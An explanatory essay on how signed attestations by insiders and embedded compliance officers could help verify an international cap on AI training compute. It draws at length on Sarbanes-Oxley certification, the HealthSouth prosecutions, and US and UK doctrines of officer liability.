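# Personal attestations and embedded compliance officers at AI developers

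## Why an AI agreement might rely on signed statements by insiders

A personal attestation is a statement of compliance that a named individual signs and is accountable for; statutes often call it a certification. An embedded compliance officer works inside a company and is paid by it, but must report violations to an outside authority. Governments already use both in fields such as company accounting and arms exports. Researchers who study how states might limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently begun to consider them too. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests that AI developers periodically submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, asserting that no forbidden research is under way or planned.

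Suppose two rival states agree that no developer in either country may train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Training creates a model by running huge amounts of data through specialized chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ operations, so a run at the cap would be ten times as large. It would keep 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for about five months if they worked at 40 percent of their peak speed. The size of a run is only a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model, but a treaty can set a numerical limit on it.

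No such cap exists. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits what a company may train.

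### Declaring and checking

Each state in the example worries that if it holds its own developers to the cap while the other does not, it will fall behind and gain little safety. Each therefore wants to check the other's compliance, which the literature calls verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from computer security, calling the party that claims to comply the Prover and the party that tests the claim the Verifier. In a two-state deal each state plays both parts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they checked each other's arsenals directly. The Verifier can also be a third party, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for civilian nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues,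 has the United States and China each run an independent verification effort.

Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that, besides catching cheats, verification deters violations through the prospect of detection. They add that it gives an honest state an official way to show its honesty, which matters if its rival already tends to suspect the worst.

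Verification usually starts with a declaration in which the developer reports which large clusters of chips it owns and what it did with them. For example, it might report that one cluster answered customers' queries from March to June and that another trained a model using a certain number of operations. The Verifier then has to establish that the reported activities took place as described and obeyed the rules, and that the developer left nothing out. A developer could omit a secret job on chips that it reported as serving customers, or an entire data center. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is about as good as its weakest check.

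Even a false declaration is useful to the Verifier, because one piece of contradicting evidence is enough to expose it. Without any declaration, the Verifier would have to prove that no violation was happening anywhere in the country.

But contradictions are hard to find from outside. Satellite images show the Verifier how big a data center is but almost nothing about what it computes, since the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve a permitted one. Engineers have proposed better instruments, such as security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and power sensors. In 2025, Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around all of these until much more research had been done. A year later, Scher's survey still listed monitoring chip use among the methods that need substantial research first, and attestations among those that would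 be straightforward to introduce.

### What insiders know

The remaining option is to learn from the people who do the work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this, which they group together as personnel-based verification.

A whistleblower program gives employees a safe channel for reporting and a reason to use it. Such a channel is hard to build because ordinary encrypted messaging does not protect someone whose employer films the office or has tampered with the laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the Prover regularly send relevant employees to a building that the Verifier secures. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so that an informant does not stand out. There the employees could check declarations about their own work against what they saw. An engineer who does not know of any violation might still know that a cluster declared to be serving customers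 in April was not. Money, anonymity and an offer of asylum could give employees more reason to report.

Interviews can reveal information even when the people being questioned don't intend to disclose it. Accomplices can agree on a story, but they may struggle to tell it consistently under questioning. Better lie detection would help interviewers, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could easily abuse it.

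Finally, national intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the Prover's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But intelligence gathering is adversarial, and third countries have trouble checking what an agency reports.

Personnel-based verification methods are cheaper than new hardware and have more precedent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programs and interviews as highly feasible within a year. These methods also protect technical ones, because somebody has to tamper with the sensor or swap the chip design, and that person could reveal it.

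Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published credits of three well-known models, which gives a rough idea of how many people could be sources. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, 85 of them core contributors. Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, 222 of them core, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, 712 of them core. These figures are old, and they were imprecise even at the time. The companies defined "contributor" differently, the GPT-4 count omits Microsoft, which supported the training, and such lists tend to leave out the people who build and maintain data centers. Still, the counts suggest that hundreds of people used to work on a frontier model.

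However, a violator does not have to tell all those people about the violation. The stated weakness of whistleblower programs is that they depend on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and spying and interviews have a similar weakness. If only a small group of carefully vetted and closely watched staff is involved, spies have fewer targets and interviewers have fewer stories to compare. Wasil and colleagues also note that a violator could evade detection through secrecy and by keeping the organization as small as possible.

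How much a second verification method adds depends on how independent it is of the first. Harack and colleagues calculate that if a violator has a 20 percent chance of evading one check and a 5 percent chance of evading another, and the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 1 percent. Baker and colleagues call their verification layers largely independent. That is plausible for a power sensor and a whistleblower, but much less plausible for a whistleblower program and an interview, because the loyal engineers who will not come forward will also lie when asked.

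Automation further reduces the number of insiders. Scher expects that by the time any agreement takes effect, AI systems will do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it. Baker and colleagues think that some people would remain, including executives, data center workers and those who oversee deployed systems. Developers could also train AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. Humans could remove that training, but they would then have something to hide themselves.

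Harack and colleagues are the most skeptical about personnel-based methods. A state has nearly unlimited freedom in how it handles its own people. It can hide the project from anyone the Verifier will meet, staff it with loyalists, or threaten families. They conclude that whistleblower systems can help in open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not in militaries or secret government projects. A commercial developer falls between the two, and is closer to the open settings as long as its government isn't helping it cheat. It hires more for skill than for loyalty, and its engineers can leave for a competitor.

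### A signature in place of silence

Suppose a developer in one of the two states trains a model past the cap against its government's wishes and logs the job as customer service. Forty people know. Some of them ran the job and may already have broken the law. Others, such as a colleague whose own project lost its chips for four months or a manager who approved an odd electricity bill, only noticed it. Under a whistleblower program, these bystanders can report it and risk their careers and friendships, or they can say nothing, which usually carries no legal penalty.

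A personal attestation prevents a manager from hiding a violation simply by keeping quiet. If the manager must sign a statement every quarter that no run has passed the cap, a manager who knows of such a run must disclose it, refuse to sign, or lie. The Verifier can ask about a missing signature, and a prosecutor can put a false statement before a court, with the manager's name and the date on it.

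Requiring insiders to sign statements raises the expected penalty for staying silent about a violation from roughly zero to the penalty for a false statement multiplied by the chance that the truth comes out later. Even a long prison term deters little if nobody else will ever talk and no log will ever surface. Attestations therefore depend on other methods to create the risk of exposure, and they make the individual signer bear it. The requirement may also help before anyone lies, because people who have to sign have a reason to find out whether the statement is true.

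An embedded compliance officer also changes the default, but through a duty to report rather than a signature. An officer who learns of the oversized run must tell the outside authority, and failing to do so is itself the breach. This duty applies all year, whereas an attestation applies only on the day it is signed and only to what its text covers. However, everyone at the company knows who has to report, and can keep evidence such as the electricity bill from the officer. The officer also draws a salary from the company under scrutiny, unlike the full-time auditors whom the verification authority would supply under Scher's proposal.

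Besides being voluntary, whistleblowing differs from both devices in that it often relies on anonymity, whereas a signature has force only because the authorities know who signed. The drawback is that the threats that worry Harack and colleagues are easier to aim when the employer or the state has a list of the people whose statements matter. They also observe that a legal obligation to tell the truth is not enough reason to believe that people will. This is surely right about a state project with a hand-picked staff, who would expect protection rather than prosecution. It applies less to the manager in the example, whose own government wants the cap to hold and would bring the charges.

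Automation affects attestations differently from methods that depend on leaks. A rule can require the holder of a particular post, such as the head of training, to sign, so it does not need hundreds of witnesses. But if AI systems plan and run most of the experiments, that person might no longer know enough to sign.

Whether such an arrangement makes silence costly depends on its details, and the same four questions bring them out in any field:

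- Who signs or reports?
- To whom?
- What must that person know?
- What happens if the person lies or stays silent?

Under Scher's proposal, employees from different divisions would sign statements to the verification authority that no restricted research is "active or planned". To vouch for this, an employee in one division would need to know a great deal about the others. Scher cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law that makes chief executives certify company accounts under criminal penalty, as a model for executives' attestations. In Scher's informal cost-benefit ranking of twelve methods for monitoring declared organizations, attestations come sixth. Scher considers them cheap but thinks they would not work against a highly competent adversary.

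## Executive certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Scher offers as a model for executives' attestations, applies to companies whose securities trade publicly in the United States. Each company's chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Executives have signed these certifications for two decades, and the Act has led to a well-known criminal trial and several economic studies, so it probably provides the best evidence of what a signature adds.

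### Why Congress wanted signatures

In November 2001 the energy trader Enron announced that it had overstated its earnings by $586 million over four years and had $3 billion in unreported obligations, figures that Senator Patrick Leahy recalled in *Senate Hearing 107-830*. The company filed for bankruptcy a month later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability*, the reform bill that followed seemed to be losing momentum until late June 2002, when a scandal broke at the telephone company WorldCom, whose books were off by some $4 billion. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30.

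Lying to investors was already a crime before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the chief executive of a collapsed company could plead ignorance and blame the accountants who prepared its figures or the auditors who checked them. Joe Biden, then a senator and a sponsor of the criminal provision, complained in the Congressional Record's *Accounting Reform* (2002) that no law required corporate officials to certify the accuracy of their financial reports. Biden thought white-collar offenders weighed their chances of getting caught and going to prison, and he said the crime had been a safe bet until then.

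Biden's original amendment also covered the chairman of the board, whom the final bill left out. Biden warned that crooked chief executives could change their titles to escape the certification requirement. The Act partly prevents this, because it also binds anyone who performs a similar function under another title.

### What the officers sign

Section 302 directs the SEC to make the two officers certify six things. In the U.S. Code they are, in substance:

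1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out no material fact that it needs in order not to mislead.
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results in all material respects.
4. The officers are responsible for the company's internal controls. They designed these so that material information reaches them, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and gave their conclusions in it.
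5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about all significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud, material or not, that involves managers or other employees with a significant role in the controls.
6. They have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge" appears only in the second and third clauses, where it protects a signer who honestly did not know of a problem. The fourth clause makes it harder to plead ignorance, because in it the officer certifies that the controls bring material information to senior officers. If the information never arrived, either the certification was wrong about the controls or someone circumvented them.

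The fifth clause covers even small frauds, which the officer reports to the auditors and the board. Section 307 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* similarly requires company lawyers to take evidence of a violation to the chief legal counsel or the chief executive and, if the response is inadequate, to the board. Neither rule creates an embedded compliance officer, because neither requires a report to the SEC.

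Section 906 requires a second certificate and attaches criminal penalties to it. The officers certify that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The certificate has no knowledge qualifier, but the U.S. Code penalizes only officers who know that the report falls short. An officer who certifies a report "knowing" that it falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. An officer who "willfully" certifies it with the same knowledge faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million.

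The difference between "knowingly" and "willfully" certifying a false report is not obvious, since people rarely sign a certificate unintentionally. A federal judge considered it when Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, challenged the provision as unconstitutionally vague. The 2004 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama in *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy* contains two readings of "willfully". In one passage, it means only intentionally and not by accident. Shortly afterwards, the judge accepts the prosecutors' stricter summary, under which the officer must know that the report is materially false, know that the law forbids certifying it, and specifically intend to break the law. On the stricter reading, an officer who knows the accounts are false but does not realize that signing is illegal commits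 only the ten-year offense.

Officers who certify a false report through carelessness do not commit a crime under the Act's certification provision. Biden assured the Senate that ignorance, mistake, accident and even sloppiness would not be criminal. The Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that the provision also appears to set no criminal penalty for failing to certify, although the code titles it "Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports". This is probably good, because a missing certificate alerts the regulator, whereas a prison term for refusing would push officers who doubt their reports to sign anyway.

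### What stands behind the signature

By the time the officers sign an annual report, independent accountants have audited the accounts, as federal securities laws have required since the 1930s. Since 1973 the SEC has generally relied on a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, to set the accounting principles that companies must follow.

The system had an obvious weakness because companies pay their own auditors, as the U.S. *Senate Report 107-205* acknowledged. Worse, companies had come to pay their auditors more for consulting than for auditing. Data that the SEC received shortly before the Act showed that accounting firms earned $2.69 in other fees for every dollar in audit fees. Meanwhile, companies corrected their published accounts more often. These corrections, called restatements, averaged 49 a year from 1990 to 1997 and 150 a year in 1999 and 2000.

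The Act bars auditors from selling clients most services that would lead them to audit their own work, such as bookkeeping and valuations. It moves the power to appoint and pay the auditor from management to the board's audit committee. The lead partner on an audit must step down from that role after five years, and company officers may not coerce or mislead the auditors.

Section 404 requires an annual assessment by management of the controls that officers vouch for in their certificates. The outside auditor must attest to that assessment, although Congress has exempted smaller companies and emerging growth companies from this second requirement. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms that audit public companies and can discipline them. Only two of its five members may be accountants. Public companies and brokers must pay fees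 to fund the board, so it does not rely on the firms it inspects for money.

Audit committees must also accept anonymous complaints about accounting from employees, section 806 protects staff of public companies who provide evidence of fraud, and section 1107 makes it a crime to retaliate against informants. An executive thinking of signing false accounts has to consider that any of these people might find or reveal the lie.

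### HealthSouth

HealthSouth was the largest operator of rehabilitation hospitals in the United States. When the Department of Justice charged Weston Smith, one of the company's chief financial officers, it traced the false accounts back to at least 1997. The certification requirement therefore took effect while the fraud was under way, so the case shows how it affected people who were already involved.

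Smith left the finance job, and more than a decade later he named the Act as one of his main reasons for quitting and refusing to continue the fraud (The Observer, *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics*, 2014). He also said that nobody had stopped earlier because stopping would have revealed what they had done. Having to sign a new certification every quarter makes continuing a fraud more dangerous, though it does not remove the fear that stopping will expose it.

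HealthSouth replaced Smith with Tadd McVay, who became finance chief in August 2002 and signed the report for the third quarter. According to the Department of Justice, McVay knew that the report did not fairly present the company's finances. The fraud lost one participant because of the requirement, but the company found another signer within the same reporting cycle. The fraud became public in March 2003, when the SEC sued. Smith was the first executive to plead guilty.

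That month, prosecutors brought what the Department of Justice believed was the country's first criminal charge for false certification under the Act. It concerned the company's report for the second quarter of 2002, which overstated cash by more than $300 million and total assets by about $1.5 billion. Prosecutors used both levels of section 906, charging McVay with knowingly causing a false certification, while another finance chief, William Owens, agreed to admit doing so willfully, as the Las Vegas Sun reported.

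The sentences were far below the maximums. McVay received home detention and probation, according to the magazine *CFO*. The Associated Press' *HealthSouth whistle-blower gets jail and $1.5 million fine* (2005) called Smith the main whistleblower. He received 27 months, the longest term in the case up to then. The court first sentenced Michael Martin, an earlier finance chief, to probation, and then to seven days in prison. After prosecutors appealed twice, the judge imposed 36 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-HealthSouth CFO Sentenced*. Smith's part in the fraud went back further than McVay's, which may explain some of the gap between their sentences, but an executive comparing the two would not conclude that coming forward leads to a lighter sentence.

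Scrushy pleaded not guilty and said he had known nothing of the fraud until days before it became public. Prosecutors had charged him with 85 counts, which they later cut to 58, three of them for willful false certification. Fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty, and five former finance chiefs testified against him, according to PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy found not guilty on all 36 charges*. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him of all 36 remaining counts.

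Observers warned against blaming the Act for Scrushy's acquittal. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that a jury with some business experience in a neutral city would have convicted quickly. Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought jurors had overlooked the certification question in a 37-page verdict form. One of them, Timothy Hoeffner, described the charge as another variation on the accusation that the chief executive had committed fraud. If jurors had believed that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, they would almost automatically have convicted him of certifying them.

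Hoeffner's remark matters beyond Alabama because a chief executive who has certified the accounts can no longer claim that nobody asked him whether they were true, but can still claim, as Scrushy did, that subordinates deceived him. Juries do not always accept this defense. Another jury convicted Bernard Ebbers, WorldCom's former chief executive, without any certification charge. The lawyers thought such a charge would probably have added one more guilty count.

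Prosecutions for false certification alone appear to have stayed rare, probably because the evidence needed to convict will often prove securities fraud as well. Prosecutors must prove that the accounts were materially false and that the officer knew it, and the Act created a separate offense for securities fraud with up to 25 years in prison. A false certification charge therefore adds little against an officer who ran the fraud, but is more useful against one who learned of it, took no part in running it and signed anyway.

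### Money and careers

Civil penalties are easier to impose than prison terms. The SEC sued Owens and Smith to recover their gains, fine them and bar them from serving as officers or directors of any public company. The Act made such bars easier to obtain by lowering the standard from "substantial unfitness" to "unfitness".

The SEC has been cautious in enforcing section 302, however. In *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn reviewed five years of enforcement actions and concluded that the agency is disinclined to pursue violations unless it also finds fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. The SEC is reluctant even though, in the firm's view, section 302 implies strict liability (liability without proof of fault).

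Section 304 instead uses clawback. If misconduct leads to material breaches of the reporting rules and the company has to restate its accounts, the chief executive and chief financial officer must repay any bonuses and stock awards they received in the 12 months after the false report came out, along with any profits from selling company shares in that period. The text does not specify whose misconduct it has to be, so on its face the rule applies even to an executive who knew nothing about it. Such a penalty gives executives a reason to look for problems, which they have reason to avoid finding if the law punishes only knowing lies.

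### What the studies found

Congress introduced executive certification together with an audit regulator, tests of internal controls and other reforms, so comparing accounts from before and after 2002 cannot show which reform caused any improvement. Counts of restatements are also hard to interpret, because better controls uncover more old errors and the number can rise even as the quality of new accounts improves.

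On June 27, 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with annual revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of these companies was August 14. This order comes closer than the Act to isolating the effect of the signature, because the later control tests and audit inspections did not yet exist.

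Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem used the order for an event study, *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* In such a study, researchers estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market and treat any remaining movement around an event, called the abnormal return, as a reaction to it. The study found no positive abnormal return for companies that certified and no negative one for companies that did not, which suggests that investors learned nothing from the oaths. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, reports from an earlier version of the study that over 95 percent of the companies certified on time and that the others were in bankruptcy or had well-publicized accounting problems. Haslem concluded in a news release from Florida State University (2007) that "the market had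 already sorted out which were good or bad."

Other researchers disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and found positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose officers certified. Hirtle estimated that the share prices of the 40 bank holding companies in the sample, all of which certified, rose 0.85 to 1 percent more than expected from the market's movement. The gains were larger for banks that were harder for outsiders to assess, for example because they held many assets that they could quickly swap for riskier ones. In the following year, analysts' forecasts of the banks' earnings moved closer together.

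Hirtle's result is suggestive, but it rests on few companies. No bank in the sample refused to certify, and the reaction was significant only for banks that signed at least five days early. Hirtle suggests that the first signatures may have settled most doubts about the other banks. The banks also certified in the two weeks around and after the Act was signed, so part of the gain could reflect investors' hopes for the wider reform.

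These findings may fit together if a signature informs outsiders only when they cannot see for themselves. That would be encouraging for AI, where outsiders see so little. But the Federal Reserve also reviewed the banks' financial reports and spot-checked the underlying information.

Share prices also measure what investors learned, not whether executives became more honest. HealthSouth's officers certified false accounts that same summer, and nobody could tell their certificate from a truthful one. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) examines conduct more directly, and found that among companies that could choose whether to certify, those that did were less likely to use accounting choices to inflate their earnings. But honest executives have the least to fear from signing, so they may have certified because they were already honest, rather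 than becoming more honest because they certified.

The effect of the signature itself is hard to isolate because certification has been mandatory for every publicly listed company in the United States since August 2002, which leaves no unsigned group for comparison. The exemptions in section 404 can help researchers study the auditor's attestation, but the officers of exempt companies still sign. The evidence that signing has an effect of its own therefore comes mostly from accounts like that of Smith, who says the certificate changed his mind. The studies do not rule out that signing changes a few people's minds in this way, and a few may be enough to expose a violation.

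### Carrying the model over to AI

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) makes the full argument for copying the Act. AI companies know far more about their models than outsiders do, profit from favorable claims, and report on their own capabilities and safety tests without independent checks or personal liability for misrepresentation. The preprint compares this with corporate accounting before 2002 and proposes adapting the Act's core remedies to AI: personal certification, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls.

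The main objection is that accountants agree on much more than AI safety researchers do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists the creation of safety standards first among the building blocks that regulation would need. It describes practices such as risk assessment before training as "nascent", and acknowledges that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for regulators to use. An executive who certifies that a model is "safe" would have no equivalent of accounting principles to apply.

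Scrushy challenged section 906 as too vague, arguing that ordinary people could not tell what "fairly presents" and "in all material respects" required of them. The court upheld the section largely because earlier cases, other statutes and long use by auditors had already given these phrases a great deal of meaning. A criminal statute about "safe" or "aligned" models could not rely on the same defense.

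Settled accounting standards make it easier to prove that a statement was false, but someone independent still has to check it. Standards and auditors did not prevent the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Senate report describes how the accounting firm for Superior Bank in Illinois certified a valuation of risky assets based on a method the firm itself had supplied as a consultant. The valuation was too high, and the bank failed.

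An agreement that caps training would avoid the worst of the standards problem because of what AI executives would have to certify. "No training run this quarter used more than 10²⁶ operations" is much closer to a cash balance than "Our model poses no unacceptable risk," which is a judgment on which experts will differ. Regulators would need rules for counting operations, such as whether to add together a first round of training and later rounds on the same model, but they could write these without first agreeing on what makes AI safe.

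Executive certification at AI developers would not avoid the shortage of auditors. An accountant can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, which usually has no stake in the answer. Records of what chips computed often come from the developer itself, and the instruments for checking them are not ready. False accounts also tend to come out when a company can no longer pay its bills, but no similar event exposes a forbidden training run. Once the run is over, the developer has the model, and there may be little evidence left except logs and electricity bills.

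American companies had independent audits for about seventy years before Congress required executives to sign certifications. An AI agreement might have to start with certifications, because they are easy to introduce, and add audits later. In that case, the clause on controls may be the most useful part of section 302 to copy. If executives had to certify that the company records the size and purpose of every large training run, and that they receive these records, inspectors would have records to check once their tools improve.

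## What a signer must know: qualifiers, sub-certifications and willful blindness

A chief executive who certifies the size of every training run vouches for work that other people did and recorded. A few words in the certificate determine how much the executive has to find out before signing, and what a prosecutor must prove if the certificate is false. Suppose the two states in the earlier example have agreed on their cap of 10²⁶ operations and are choosing between four versions of the certificate.

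| What the executive signs | What makes it false | What a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| "No run this quarter exceeded the cap." | Any run above the cap | The run happened, and the executive knew |
| "To my knowledge, no run exceeded the cap." | The executive knew of such a run | The same |
| "After reasonable inquiry, I know of no run above the cap." | The executive knew of such a run, or made no reasonable inquiry | Knowledge of the run, or knowledge that the inquiry was missing or a sham |
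| "We log every run above 10²⁵ operations and tested the log this quarter." | The log does not cover such runs, or nobody tested it | The gap or missing test, and that the executive knew of it |

The last column assumes an offense that punishes only knowing lies, like the certification offense in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The first two versions are nearly equivalent in a criminal court. They differ more in front of a regulator if the law allows penalties without fault, because the regulator can then treat the unqualified statement as a breach as soon as the run comes to light. That gives the executive a reason to check before signing. The words "to my knowledge" remove much of that incentive, since an executive who never looked can sign truthfully.

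But honest people can also sign unqualified statements that turn out to be false. In April 2018 Facebook began cutting apps off from the data of users who had not opened them for 90 days, and it told users so. Because of a coding error, some apps kept receiving the data. An engineer noticed the error only in June 2020, according to the *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer privacy. Anyone who had certified in 2019 that the cutoff worked would have signed a false statement in good faith. A witness in the same investigation said it is hard to know for sure that a feature never used a piece of data, because you have to "make your way down the long tail of things". Training runs are fewer and larger than data requests, so they should be easier to count, though an honest executive might still miss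 a run split across several clusters.

The third version is a compromise, and American lawyers already work under something like it. When they sign a court filing, they certify that they made a reasonable inquiry into its claims. An executive who did inquire should be able to produce emails and test results, and the absence of such records is easier to show than a state of mind. But people will argue about what "reasonable" means unless the rules list minimum steps, such as comparing the ten largest runs with the electricity bills.

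The fourth version resembles the clause on internal controls in section 302. Inspectors can check it against documents, but it can be true even if a run bypassed the log and broke the cap. It probably works best alongside one of the other three.

### Signatures from below

Few chief executives could make such an inquiry alone, so companies collect sub-certifications, statements that subordinates sign so that a superior can rely on them. At a developer with six large clusters, the cascade might run like this:

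1. The engineer in charge of each cluster signs that its job log is complete, and lists any job whose purpose is unclear.
2. The head of each training team signs for the number of operations in each of the team's runs.
3. A finance manager signs that spending on chips and electricity fits the declared runs.
4. The head of computing compares these statements, resolves the discrepancies and signs for the company's total.
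5. The chief executive signs the certificate that goes to the authorities.

The cascade directs narrow questions to people who can answer them. An engineer cannot know whether the whole company obeyed the cap, but does know whether the log for cluster four has a gap. The cascade also produces a file of signed, dated statements. If a forbidden run comes to light, investigators can start with the person who signed the false statement at the lowest level. That person may then testify against superiors, as HealthSouth's finance chiefs did against Scrushy.

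The same sub-certifications can make the chief executive harder to convict. Where the offense requires knowledge, an executive who honestly believed a false report has not committed it, and a file of sub-certifications that report no problems is good evidence of honest belief.

Doubts can also get lost on the way up. Suppose the engineer on cluster four lists job 118 as unexplained. The head of computing hears that it was probably a test and reports no material exceptions. The chief executive then signs without learning of the doubt, though nobody has clearly lied. If three managers stand between the engineer and the chief executive, and each passes on 80 percent of doubts, about half reach the chief executive (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Sending the engineers' exceptions upward word for word, with a copy to the authorities, would avoid most of this loss. It would also make it harder for the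 chief executive to claim ignorance, since the exceptions would be in the folder.

### Arranging not to know

A law against knowing lies would be easy to evade if executives could arrange for nobody to tell them the facts. American courts try to prevent this with the doctrine of willful blindness, under which deliberately avoiding a fact can count as knowing it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case available on FindLaw.

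The French company SEB had patented a fryer with a cool outer surface. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one there with no US patent markings and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, without telling him that it was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a reassuring letter. Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent, and there was no direct evidence that it had known of SEB's patent before SEB sued Pentalpha's American customer.

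Eight of the nine justices held that a jury could find knowledge anyway. Their test has two parts:

- The defendant personally thought that the fact was very probably true.
- The defendant did something on purpose to keep from finding out.

The lawyer's letter worked much like a sub-certification. It did not protect Pentalpha, because the company had withheld what the lawyer most needed to know, and the Court treated this as especially strong evidence of willful blindness. An executive runs the same risk by relying on clean statements from subordinates after withholding important information from them.

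The Court distinguished willful blindness from the lesser faults of recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk of wrongdoing and goes ahead, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not. The justices rejected the lower court's standard of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" because it required neither a belief in a high probability nor any active effort to avoid the truth.

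Three chief executives at AI developers could each sign the same false certificate with a different state of mind. The first is willfully blind: she sees an electricity bill twice as high as the declared runs can explain, concludes that somebody has probably broken the cap, and tells the head of computing to stop sending figures. The second is reckless, because he sees the bill, thinks a violation is possible but unlikely, and signs without asking. The third never looks at the bill and is at most negligent. A statute that requires knowledge covers only the first, and then only if someone can prove her belief and her instruction, which may never have been written down. Adding "after reasonable inquiry" to the certificate would also expose the second, who would be certifying an inquiry he knew had not taken place.

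Justice Anthony Kennedy, the lone dissenter, objected that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. Drafters of an AI law could avoid that argument by writing willful blindness into the offense.

### Liability without knowledge

Legislators can also drop the knowledge requirement. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from food and drug law, American courts convict executives of certain offenses because of the position they held. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the general manager of a company that had shipped adulterated and mislabeled drugs, without proof that he knew about the violations. The Court reasoned that Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least inform themselves rather than on the public, which could not.

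*United States v. Park* (1975) is closer to the problem of sub-certification. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with some 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, warned Park by letter, and found rodents there again a few months later. Park said he had asked about the problem, learned that a vice president was dealing with it, and had to rely on his staff. The Court upheld his conviction. Prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation and that he failed to do so. An officer can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but trusting subordinates is not enough. Park also had reason to doubt his subordinates because of earlier trouble at another warehouse.

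Park paid a fine of only $250, but sentences can be heavier. In 2015 a judge gave two egg producers, Austin and Peter DeCoster, three months in jail each after a salmonella outbreak, though they did not admit in their guilty pleas that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The basic offense under the food and drug law carries at most a year in prison, and courts would probably resist a long sentence for someone who did not know about the violation. The doctrine can still deter effectively, because a one-year term that prosecutors obtain in one case out of five has the same expected length as a twenty-year term that they obtain in one out of a hundred.

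The larger problem is that if ignorance is no excuse, an executive who discovers a violation is already liable for it and may decide to hide it. An AI law based on *Park* would need to offer leniency to executives who report promptly.

The United Kingdom's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later expanded to most other financial firms, falls between these approaches. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalize the manager for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. An earlier version would have required managers to prove they had taken such steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016, so the regulator has to prove they did not. The usual penalties are fines and bans from the industry.

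In 2023 the bank regulator fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed 2018 move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. A supplier had told the bank it was ready for the move, and the regulator found that Abarca had not done enough to check that this was true. It judged him by what he had done to test the supplier's assurance. It did not have to prove that he knew of a problem, as a knowledge standard would require, and his position alone did not make him liable, as it might have under *Park*. Judging signers by what they did to test assurances is probably the most useful of the three standards for AI developers, but it requires a regulator who knows what a competent head of training would have checked.

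### Zuckerberg's quarterly certificate

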